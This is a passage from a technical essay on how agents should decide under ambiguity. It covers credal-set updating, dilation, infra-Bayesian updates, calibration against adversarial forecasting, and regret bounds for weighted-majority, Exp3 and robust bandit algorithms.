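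In the example of the two covered coins, the adversary chooses the second coin's bias, *b*. If it must choose *b* before the report, it can't ensure that the first coin is tails both after a match and after a mismatch, so the agent should keep its ticket. If it could choose *b* after hearing the report, it could make the ticket worthless every time. An agent facing that adversary should sell the ticket for $0.05, but it should never have paid $0.40 for it. The agent that loses $0.35 assumes the first kind of adversary when it buys and the second kind when it sells.

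This gives a practical test for when dilation should guide a choice, but the agent must know something about where the news comes from. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues similarly that, in statistics, choosing an updating rule can't be separated from making an assumption about how information came to be missing. It treats the opposite effect, contraction, as equally unsettling. In contraction, the range narrows whatever the agent learns, and it is hard to see how an agent could rule out the same values after every possible observation if it couldn't rule them out beforehand.

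### Making the credal set rectangular

Economists have looked for conditions under which an agent's later choices agree with its plans, a property they call dynamic consistency. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives one for agents that follow maximin at every stage and give every possible observation positive probability. These agents are dynamically consistent exactly when their credal set is rectangular and they update by conditioning each probability function in it.

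To test whether a set is rectangular, take the probabilities of the possible pieces of news from one function in the set. Take the probabilities given one piece of news from a second function, and those given the other piece of news from a third. If *N* is one piece of news and *N*′ the other, this gives the new function

*m*(*N*) × *p*(· | *N*) + *m*(*N*′) × *q*(· | *N*′)

where *m*, *p* and *q* are any functions in the set. The set is rectangular if it already contains every function that we can build in this way. The worst case after each piece of news can then occur together with the worst case after the other, so the agent allows for both when it plans.

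The credal set for the covered coins isn't rectangular. The first coin is certainly tails after a match under the function with *b* = 0, and certainly tails after a mismatch under the function with *b* = 1. Combining these conditional probabilities gives a function under which the first coin is certainly tails. To make the set rectangular, the agent would have to include this function and others like it until its credence in heads ran from 0 to 1 before the report. The bookie could no longer exploit the agent, because it would refuse to pay anything for the ticket, but the agent would also no longer believe that the fair coin is fair.

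This is a serious drawback if the agent knows the coin is fair. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency "may be limiting", but argue that without it we also need to say how an agent resolves conflicts between its earlier and later selves. Their condition is reasonable if the agent knows little about how different pieces of news relate to the event, but much less reasonable if it has good evidence about the overall odds.

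### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the original credal set and change the updating rule. Their example uses an urn with 120 balls, 40 of them black and the other 80 red or yellow. Suppose the agent's credence in red runs from 1/4 to 5/12. In one problem it chooses between bets that pay $1 on black or $1 on red. In another, both bets also pay $1 on yellow. As in Ellsberg's problem, the agent prefers black in the first case and "red or yellow" in the second:

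| Bet | Worst-case expected value before any news |
|---|---|
| Black | $0.33 |
| Red | $0.25 |
| Black or yellow | $0.58 |
| Red or yellow | $0.67 |

Now someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow before the agent chooses. If it isn't, the payments on yellow no longer matter, and both problems become a choice between betting on black and betting on red. Conditioning every probability function on this gives black a probability from 4/9 to 4/7 and red a probability from 3/7 to 5/9. The agent now prefers black in both problems, although it had planned to bet on red in the problem that also paid on yellow.

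A rectangular set would avoid this reversal by removing the original preference. To make the agent's set rectangular, we would have to let its credence in black range from about 0.26 to 0.43, even though it knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. The worst-case expected value would then be $0.57 for "red or yellow" and $0.58 for "black or yellow", so the agent would no longer make the usual pair of Ellsberg choices.

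Hanany and Klibanoff instead have the agent condition only some of its probability functions, chosen so that its original plan remains optimal. In the problem that pays nothing on yellow, it keeps functions that give black a probability of at least 1/2 after the news. In the other problem, it keeps those that give black at most 1/2. A single function that makes black and red equally likely would satisfy both conditions. But if we add a third option that pays 19/36 of a dollar on either black or red, the agent needs a probability of at least 19/36 for black in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other, so no single function works for both. Its updated beliefs therefore have to depend on the options it had, and can also depend on which one it chose.

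The same approach works for the agent with the ticket. After either a match or a mismatch, it could drop every function that gives heads a probability below 0.05. The ticket would then be worth at least the five cents the agent could sell it for. This policy is consistent, but it is an odd account of learning, because the report gives the agent no evidence against the functions it drops. The agent drops them only because they would interfere with its plan.

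Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, regard such consequences as a reason to reject the whole approach. They argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as considering irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information. They also argue that the sets of probabilities in these theories aren't beliefs in the economist's sense, because there is no useful notion of updating them.

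The article led a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* that included several replies. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories of ambiguity aversion had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. But he argues that a rational agent should aim for robust choices, which depend on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Rejoinder* (2009), grant that Gilboa, Schmeidler and others had exposed real weaknesses in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

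The objection about information is correct for a maximin agent that conditions and looks ahead, as the $0.30 payment shows, but not for an agent that can keep to its plan. The objection about updating is harder to answer because every remedy so far either discards knowledge or makes beliefs depend on plans.

### Carrying along the branch that didn't happen

Kosoy and Appel accept that the plan matters, but they record it separately from the beliefs. Kosoy explained on AXRP that a maximin plan often hedges between different possible events. When one of them happens, ordinary conditioning discards the others, so the agent loses its reason for the hedge. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the information the agent needs to see why its plan was good.

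The rule follows from writing out the value of a plan. Suppose the agent will learn either *N* or not-*N*. If it plans to take option *f* after *N*, the plan's expected value under a function *p* is

*p*(*N*) × *E*ₚ(*f* | *N*) + *c*ₚ

where *c*ₚ is *p*(not-*N*) times the expected value under *p* of what the agent plans to do after not-*N*. The maximin rule compares plans by the lowest of these totals over all *p* in the set.

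After learning *N*, the agent can go on using the same totals. For each function it keeps two things:

- the function's probabilities for the states that are still possible, without scaling them up to add to 1
- the number *c*ₚ, which is what the agent expected to get, under that function, from the branch that didn't happen

It then chooses the option whose lowest total is highest. If its original plan was optimal, no other option can now look better, because switching to it would also have improved the plan. Ordinary conditioning instead drops *c*ₚ from each total and divides the rest by *p*(*N*). This makes no difference to a Bayesian, who has only one function, because it subtracts the same constant from every option's value and rescales them all by the same positive number. With many functions, the constant and the scale differ from one function to another, so conditioning can change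 which function gives an option its lowest value.

When the agent applies the rule to the ticket after a match, *c*ₚ depends on what it had planned to do after a mismatch. If it had planned to keep the ticket then too, *c*ₚ is the probability of a mismatch in which the first coin lands heads, 0.5(1 − *b*). If it had planned to sell, *c*ₚ is 0.5 × $0.05 = $0.025.

| Plan after a mismatch | Value of keeping after a match | Value of selling after a match |
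|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.5*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*), always $0.50 | 0.025 + 0.5(1 − *b*), at worst $0.025 |
| Sell | 0.5*b* + 0.025, at worst $0.025 | 0.025 + 0.025, always $0.05 |

An agent that planned to keep the ticket therefore keeps it, without having to resist temptation. But one that planned to sell after a mismatch also sells after a match, because selling after either report looks right given that it sells after the other. Since the update can keep an agent on a bad plan, the agent still has to compare whole plans at the start. Keeping the ticket whichever report it gets is worth $0.50, while selling it either way is worth only $0.05.

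Appel, writing as Diffractor, gives an example with no tickets. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose it would say "tails" on tails, which raises its reward in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS.

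If the coin lands heads and the agent merely conditions, the two answers look equally good, since each could earn 1 or 0. The infra-Bayesian update adds what the agent expected from tails, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS:

| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

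The agent says "tails", as it would have planned to, because this protects it in REVERSE HEADS, the environment where it was going to do worse anyway.

The idea of filling in the missing branch predates infra-Bayesianism. In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a family of update rules in which the agent compares options as if it would have received some fixed result had the news been different. One of these rules assumes the best possible result in the missing branch. The worst probability function is then generally one that makes that branch as unlikely as possible. This leads to maximum likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the functions that gave the actual news the highest probability and conditions them on it.

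Maximum likelihood updating works well for the green and red signals. After green, the agent discards the function that gave green a 1 per cent chance and keeps its ticket. The rule doesn't help with the two coins, because every function gave a match probability 0.5. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives a different rule from axioms, which is to condition every function. That rule keeps both functions in the signal example. The infra-Bayesian update handles both cases, because it fills in the agent's actual plan rather than an imaginary prize.

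### What might have happened

An infra-Bayesian's choices depend on events that it knows didn't occur. Suppose two agents with the same credal set each own a ticket that pays $1 if the first coin landed heads. The second agent's ticket would have been void after a mismatch, with a $0.40 refund. The helper reports a match, so the two tickets now pay the same in every remaining state. Yet the first agent keeps its ticket, while the second sells for $0.05. The second agent still counts the refund it would have got after a mismatch, so it values keeping the ticket at $0.20 in the worst case and selling it at $0.225.

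Elga would presumably object, as he did in Sally's case, that two agents shouldn't choose differently when their options are alike in everything they care about. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs also applies. The infra-Bayesian can answer that the ordinary ticket was a hedge. A bias that made it a bad ticket after a match would have made it a good one after a mismatch, so the agent could safely value it at $0.50. The refundable ticket never offered this protection. This explains why the agent should have wanted to be someone who keeps the ordinary ticket. It is less clear why that gives the agent a reason to keep the ticket now that it knows the hedge can no longer pay.

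In Kosoy's example, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. When the coin lands heads, an agent that now ignores the tails case refuses to pay, while an infra-Bayesian that has modelled Omega's prediction pays $100 and gets nothing in return. Kosoy counts this as a success because the agent is following the policy that was best before the toss, but someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities should matter will count it as a mistake.

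The update also requires more computation than conditioning does. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), adamShimi points out that the agent can decide as it goes along and still act as it would have committed to act, but it has to work out what it would have gained in the branches that didn't happen. With two coins this takes one line of arithmetic, but in a long series of decisions, every observation adds another branch that the agent has to value under every function in its set.

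## How much can the predictor win over many rounds?

An agent can learn from its results over a long series of bets, so the important measure is how fast Omega's winnings grow. If Omega can always find a question that a predictable bettor will get wrong, it wins $10,000 in 10,000 rounds. An agent that randomises and keeps track of what each choice has earned can keep its losses growing only as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round approaches zero.

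### Forecasts that an adversary can defeat

Statisticians encountered a version of Omega's scheme in weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains about 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 70 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian's prior gives probability 1 to its own forecasts being calibrated. But *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes 1985) showed that no prior produces calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of weather. In the proof, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it, so that a forecast of 30 per cent might be followed by an 80 per cent chance of rain.

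Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simpler adversary, which makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. It then rains after every forecast of 30 per cent and never after a forecast of 70 per cent. A forecaster that noticed this and raised its forecast from 30 to 100 per cent would get a dry day. The adversary beats any deterministic forecaster because it only has to know the forecast before it chooses the weather. Dawid had also pointed out that a Bayesian can't correct its forecasts for past miscalibration without giving up coherence.

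A Bayesian can stay miscalibrated even if nobody is working against it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a coin whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length. After 127 flips, 85 of them heads, a bettor who assumes the coin has a fixed bias is about 95 per cent sure the bias is between 0.58 and 0.75. The next 128 flips are all tails, an outcome the bettor had given a probability of less than one in 10³⁵. More data won't help, because conditioning can only shift probability between fixed biases.

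An outsider would also struggle to correct the bettor's forecasts, because among the flips on which its credence in heads is above 0.6, the share that land heads keeps swinging between about 60 and 86 per cent. Foster and Hart regard getting the frequency after each forecast to settle as the hard part of calibration, since the forecast can't match the frequency until then.

### Randomised forecasts

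Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster that chooses its forecasts at random can be calibrated even if an adversary chooses the weather. The adversary may know the probability of each forecast, but it must choose the weather before the forecast is drawn.

Foster and Hart explain this result by forecast-hedging, in which today's errors tend to offset past ones. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 40 per cent and too rarely after forecasts of 50 per cent. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain would make the record for 40 per cent worse and the record for 50 per cent better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel, so on average the overall record doesn't get much worse, whether or not it rains. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting",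 because the forecaster isn't really predicting tomorrow's weather.

A deterministic forecaster can still achieve a weaker form of calibration, which pools days with nearly equal forecasts. Against the adversary that makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent, the forecaster could alternate between 49 and 51 per cent. It would rain after every forecast of 49 and stay dry after every forecast of 51, but overall it would rain on half the days. Knowing the forecast in advance doesn't help the adversary. Foster and Hart argue that decision makers lose little by pooling, because someone who is almost indifferent between two actions hardly cares which one they take.

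That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for Bob, because he still bets when his credence is close to one half and can lose every time.

### Weighting plans by their record

Since calibrated forecasts don't protect Bob's money, he needs a method that works on the bets themselves. Weighted-majority methods do this by combining *N* fixed plans, such as "always bet yes" and "always bet no":

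1. Start by giving every plan a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw a plan at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow it.
3. On learning the right answer, multiply the weight of every plan that was wrong by *e*^(−η), where η is a small positive number chosen in advance.

Let *M* be the agent's expected number of mistakes over *T* rounds, and *m* the number that the best single plan would have made. The total weight starts at *N*. It ends at *e*^(−η*m*) or more, because the best plan alone has that much weight. In a round where the agent has a probability *q* of being wrong, the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − *q* + *q* × *e*^(−η). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most *e*^(−η*q* + η²/8). Multiplying the factors for all *T* rounds gives

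*e*^(−η*m*) ≤ *N* × *e*^(−η*M* + η²*T*/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

*M* ≤ *m* + (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which gives

*M* ≤ *m* + √((*T*/2) ln *N*)

The agent therefore makes at most √((*T*/2) ln *N*) more mistakes, on average, than the best plan in hindsight. With two plans and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59. One of the two fixed answers must be right at least half the time, so the agent makes at most 5,059 mistakes on average. In the two-question bet, it therefore gains at least $11,000 − 2.1 × $5,059, or about $376, on average. This holds even if Omega knows the weights and adapts its questions to everything that has happened, as long as it can't foresee the draw.

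A hidden fair coin would do slightly better in the worst case, since it earns five cents a round on average, or $500 in total. But it earns no more than that when the answers favour one side:

| Share of rounds with the answer yes | Fair coin, on average | Weighted plans, on average at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $376 |
| 60% | $500 | $2,476 |
| 90% | $500 | $8,776 |

The method is close to Bayesian learning. With η set for 10,000 rounds, the weights match the credences of a Bayesian who starts out undecided between the hypothesis that yes has a 50.6 per cent chance of being right in every round and the hypothesis that no has that chance. But the Bayesian always bets on the side with more weight, so Omega can foresee the bet, while the weighted-majority agent bets on each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight.

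If Omega can foresee each draw, the guarantee fails, and the agent may be wrong in all 10,000 rounds. "Always bet yes" might have been right on half of the questions Omega asked, but Omega would have asked an agent following that plan different questions.

### Learning what each act pays

The agent can deal with an Omega that foresees the draw by recording what each act pays, instead of which answer was right, and by including refusal among the acts. It then learns only the result of the act it took. Learning theorists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines.

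Exp3, a standard algorithm for this setting, also weights acts by their record. It divides each loss by the probability of choosing that act, so its estimates are correct on average even though it gets only one result per round. These estimates vary more, so with *K* acts the last term in the bound on losses changes from η*T*/8 to η*TK*/2. If the worst possible result in a round counts as 1 and the best as 0, the best choice of η limits the extra loss over the best fixed act to at most √(2*TK* ln *K*). The difference between winning and losing the two-question bet is $2.10, so with three acts and 10,000 rounds the bound is about $539.

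The bound holds even if Omega sees which act the agent is about to take. Omega's response to each possible act determines that act's payoff for the round, such as −$1 for betting yes, −$1 for betting no and nothing for refusing. The agent compares the acts by these payoffs, so in this example it learns to refuse. The bound does require that Omega can't foresee the draws in later rounds, because it could use them when choosing its responses.

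| Situation | Best fixed act, per round | Agent's average total after 10,000 rounds, at least | After 1,000,000 rounds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega foresees each draw and makes every bet lose | $0 | −$539 | −$5,392 |
| Omega can't foresee the draws | $0.05 or more | −$39 | +$44,608 |
| Yes has a 60% chance of being right in every round | $0.26 | +$2,061 | +$254,608 |

In the first row, the largest possible average loss falls from about five cents a round to half a cent. Alice's stopping rule, which capped her losses at $1.10, lost much less to Omega than Exp3 does, because Exp3, unlike Alice, keeps testing acts that have done badly.

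### Hypotheses that only constrain the outcome

Exp3's bound grows with the number of acts, so it is useless if there are infinitely many. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University, developed an alternative based on credal sets, later renamed robust bandits. A hypothesis assigns every act a credal set of possible outcome distributions. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. Each round has three steps:

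1. The agent chooses an act.
2. An adversary sees the act and picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to it.
3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward, which is a known function of the act and the outcome.

Let *V* be the best worst-case expected reward that any act has under the true hypothesis. Regret over *T* rounds is then

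*T* × *V* − (the agent's expected total reward)

The benchmark is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what the adversary would do. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the agent's average reward eventually reaches *V* or more.

One useful hypothesis about Omega's game is that betting may pay anything from −$1 to +$1.10 and refusing pays nothing. Its *V* is zero, so an agent that can learn this hypothesis loses less and less per round, however well Omega predicts it. A second hypothesis might be that a bet on yes always has a 60 per cent chance of winning, which gives a *V* of $0.26. If the second is true, so is the first, because the first allows any payoff from betting within that range.

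Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret for every hypothesis must get about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more. So an agent that plans for the worst case need not keep refusing to bet when betting is profitable.

Kosoy's main example is a city that sets its traffic lights anew each day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road is constant but unknown, and so is the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. How people divide their trips between the two may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The city wants to minimise the time drivers spend waiting.

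A stochastic bandit method assumes that each setting of the lights has a fixed average result, which isn't true here. Exp3 can't handle infinitely many settings. Adversarial methods for infinitely many acts need the reward to depend on the act in some regular way, but here the reward could change abruptly, because drivers might all switch roads once a red light lasts longer than a certain time. In Kosoy's model, the agent only has to learn the two constants, and its regret grows roughly as √*T*.

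### The bounds and their conditions

Kosoy's general bound also grows as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, under four conditions:

- A hypothesis constrains only the average outcome of each act.
- It does so through equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too sharply with it.
- A finite list of unknown numbers determines the hypothesis, and these numbers enter the equations linearly.

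The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and plays the best maximin act under the most optimistic of them. If the act does as well as that hypothesis predicts, the agent loses nothing. If it does worse, the agent can use the result to discard hypotheses. The bound gets worse as the number of unknowns grows and when the solutions of the equations barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Kosoy proves that some dependence on both is unavoidable.

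The condition on equations is restrictive because some natural things to learn about a bookmaker are inequalities, such as "Yes has at least a 60 per cent chance of being right". Kosoy warns that hypotheses which are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. For one family that comes close to inequalities in *D* dimensions, she shows regret can grow as fast as *T*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)), which is *T*^0.9 when *D* is 21. This isn't a problem in the two-question bet, because Exp3 can handle three acts without any such condition.

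Appel and Kosoy extend the framework to much more general hypotheses, including ones about problems where the agent makes several decisions per round, each affecting the next. The adversary may respond to the whole history. In the linear case, their bound grows in proportion to the number of unknowns instead of its square. For problems with finitely many states and actions, their bound grows as √*T*, while the earlier one grew as *T*^(2/3).

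Their algorithm needs a running estimate of what each act leads to, which it gets by imitating a prediction market. Kosoy used a similar method in her 2017 paper on forecasting with partial hypotheses. Imaginary gamblers bet against the forecaster, and each hypothesis on a list has gamblers whose bets are profitable if it is true. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts must eventually agree with every true hypothesis on the list.

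This doesn't contradict Oakes, because the forecasts don't have to be accurate about anything that the true hypotheses leave open. If the only true hypothesis is that anything may happen, any forecast is consistent with it.

None of this work showed that an agent could do the calculations in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first such result. It covers problems where the possible acts and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward and the constraints are linear, and the set of solutions to the constraints is not tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball.

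Their learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of acts and average outcomes it considers possible. It picks the act with the best worst case, with a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. Once an act's results have strayed far enough outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it to include them. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with *T*. The learner's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, and its regret grows roughly as √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak had a regret bound of *T*^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √*T* when they gave it their notes.

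Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. The problem is NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, or if the acts form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In both cases, finding the best act is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which this step is easy but learning is still hard. The √*T* bounds therefore show how few rounds an agent needs, but outside a narrow class of problems they don't show that a real program could achieve the bounds.

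### What the guarantees leave out

For the two-question bet, standard bandit methods already do as well as robust ones. Kosoy and Pathak note that, with finitely many acts, robust bandits reduce to adversarial bandits, so Exp3 is enough. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees an average of *V* for some act. That act's payoffs then average at least *V* in every round, whatever the adversary does, so an agent that nearly matches the best fixed act also nearly matches *V*. Limiting Omega's winnings here therefore doesn't require credal sets. Kosoy's deterministic algorithm does have one advantage over Exp3, in that its guarantee holds even if the adversary knows exactly what the agent will do in every later round.

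The robust benchmark is also weak, and Kosoy calls it a "weaker notion of regret" than the usual one for adversarial bandits. Suppose the right answer is yes for 6,000 rounds and then no for 4,000. Always betting yes would earn $2,600, and Exp3 guarantees $539 less. But if the only true hypothesis in the agent's list is that betting may pay anything, *V* is zero, and an agent that refused every bet would have no regret.

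Appel and Kosoy have a good reason to accept the weaker benchmark in more complicated problems. When a round has many steps, regret against the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the learner does. But neither benchmark accounts for how an act affects later rounds. If a bookmaker offered better odds tomorrow to everyone who bet today, an agent could have low regret by either benchmark and still miss most of the money it could have made.

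The guarantees also take a long time to become useful. When Omega can't foresee the draws, Exp3's bound guarantees a profit only after about 11,600 rounds. An agent that starts with $100 and can't borrow could go broke long before that.

More fundamentally, these results assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit problem, every act is available again in the next round, so a bad experiment loses one round's reward. In Appel and Kosoy's problems with many steps, the agent starts afresh after each episode. But suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which leads to a permanent loss, and it has no evidence about which. Whichever door it opens, it does as badly as possible in the world where that door is the dangerous one. No method can guarantee low regret in both worlds, because the agent finds out which world it is in only by choosing.
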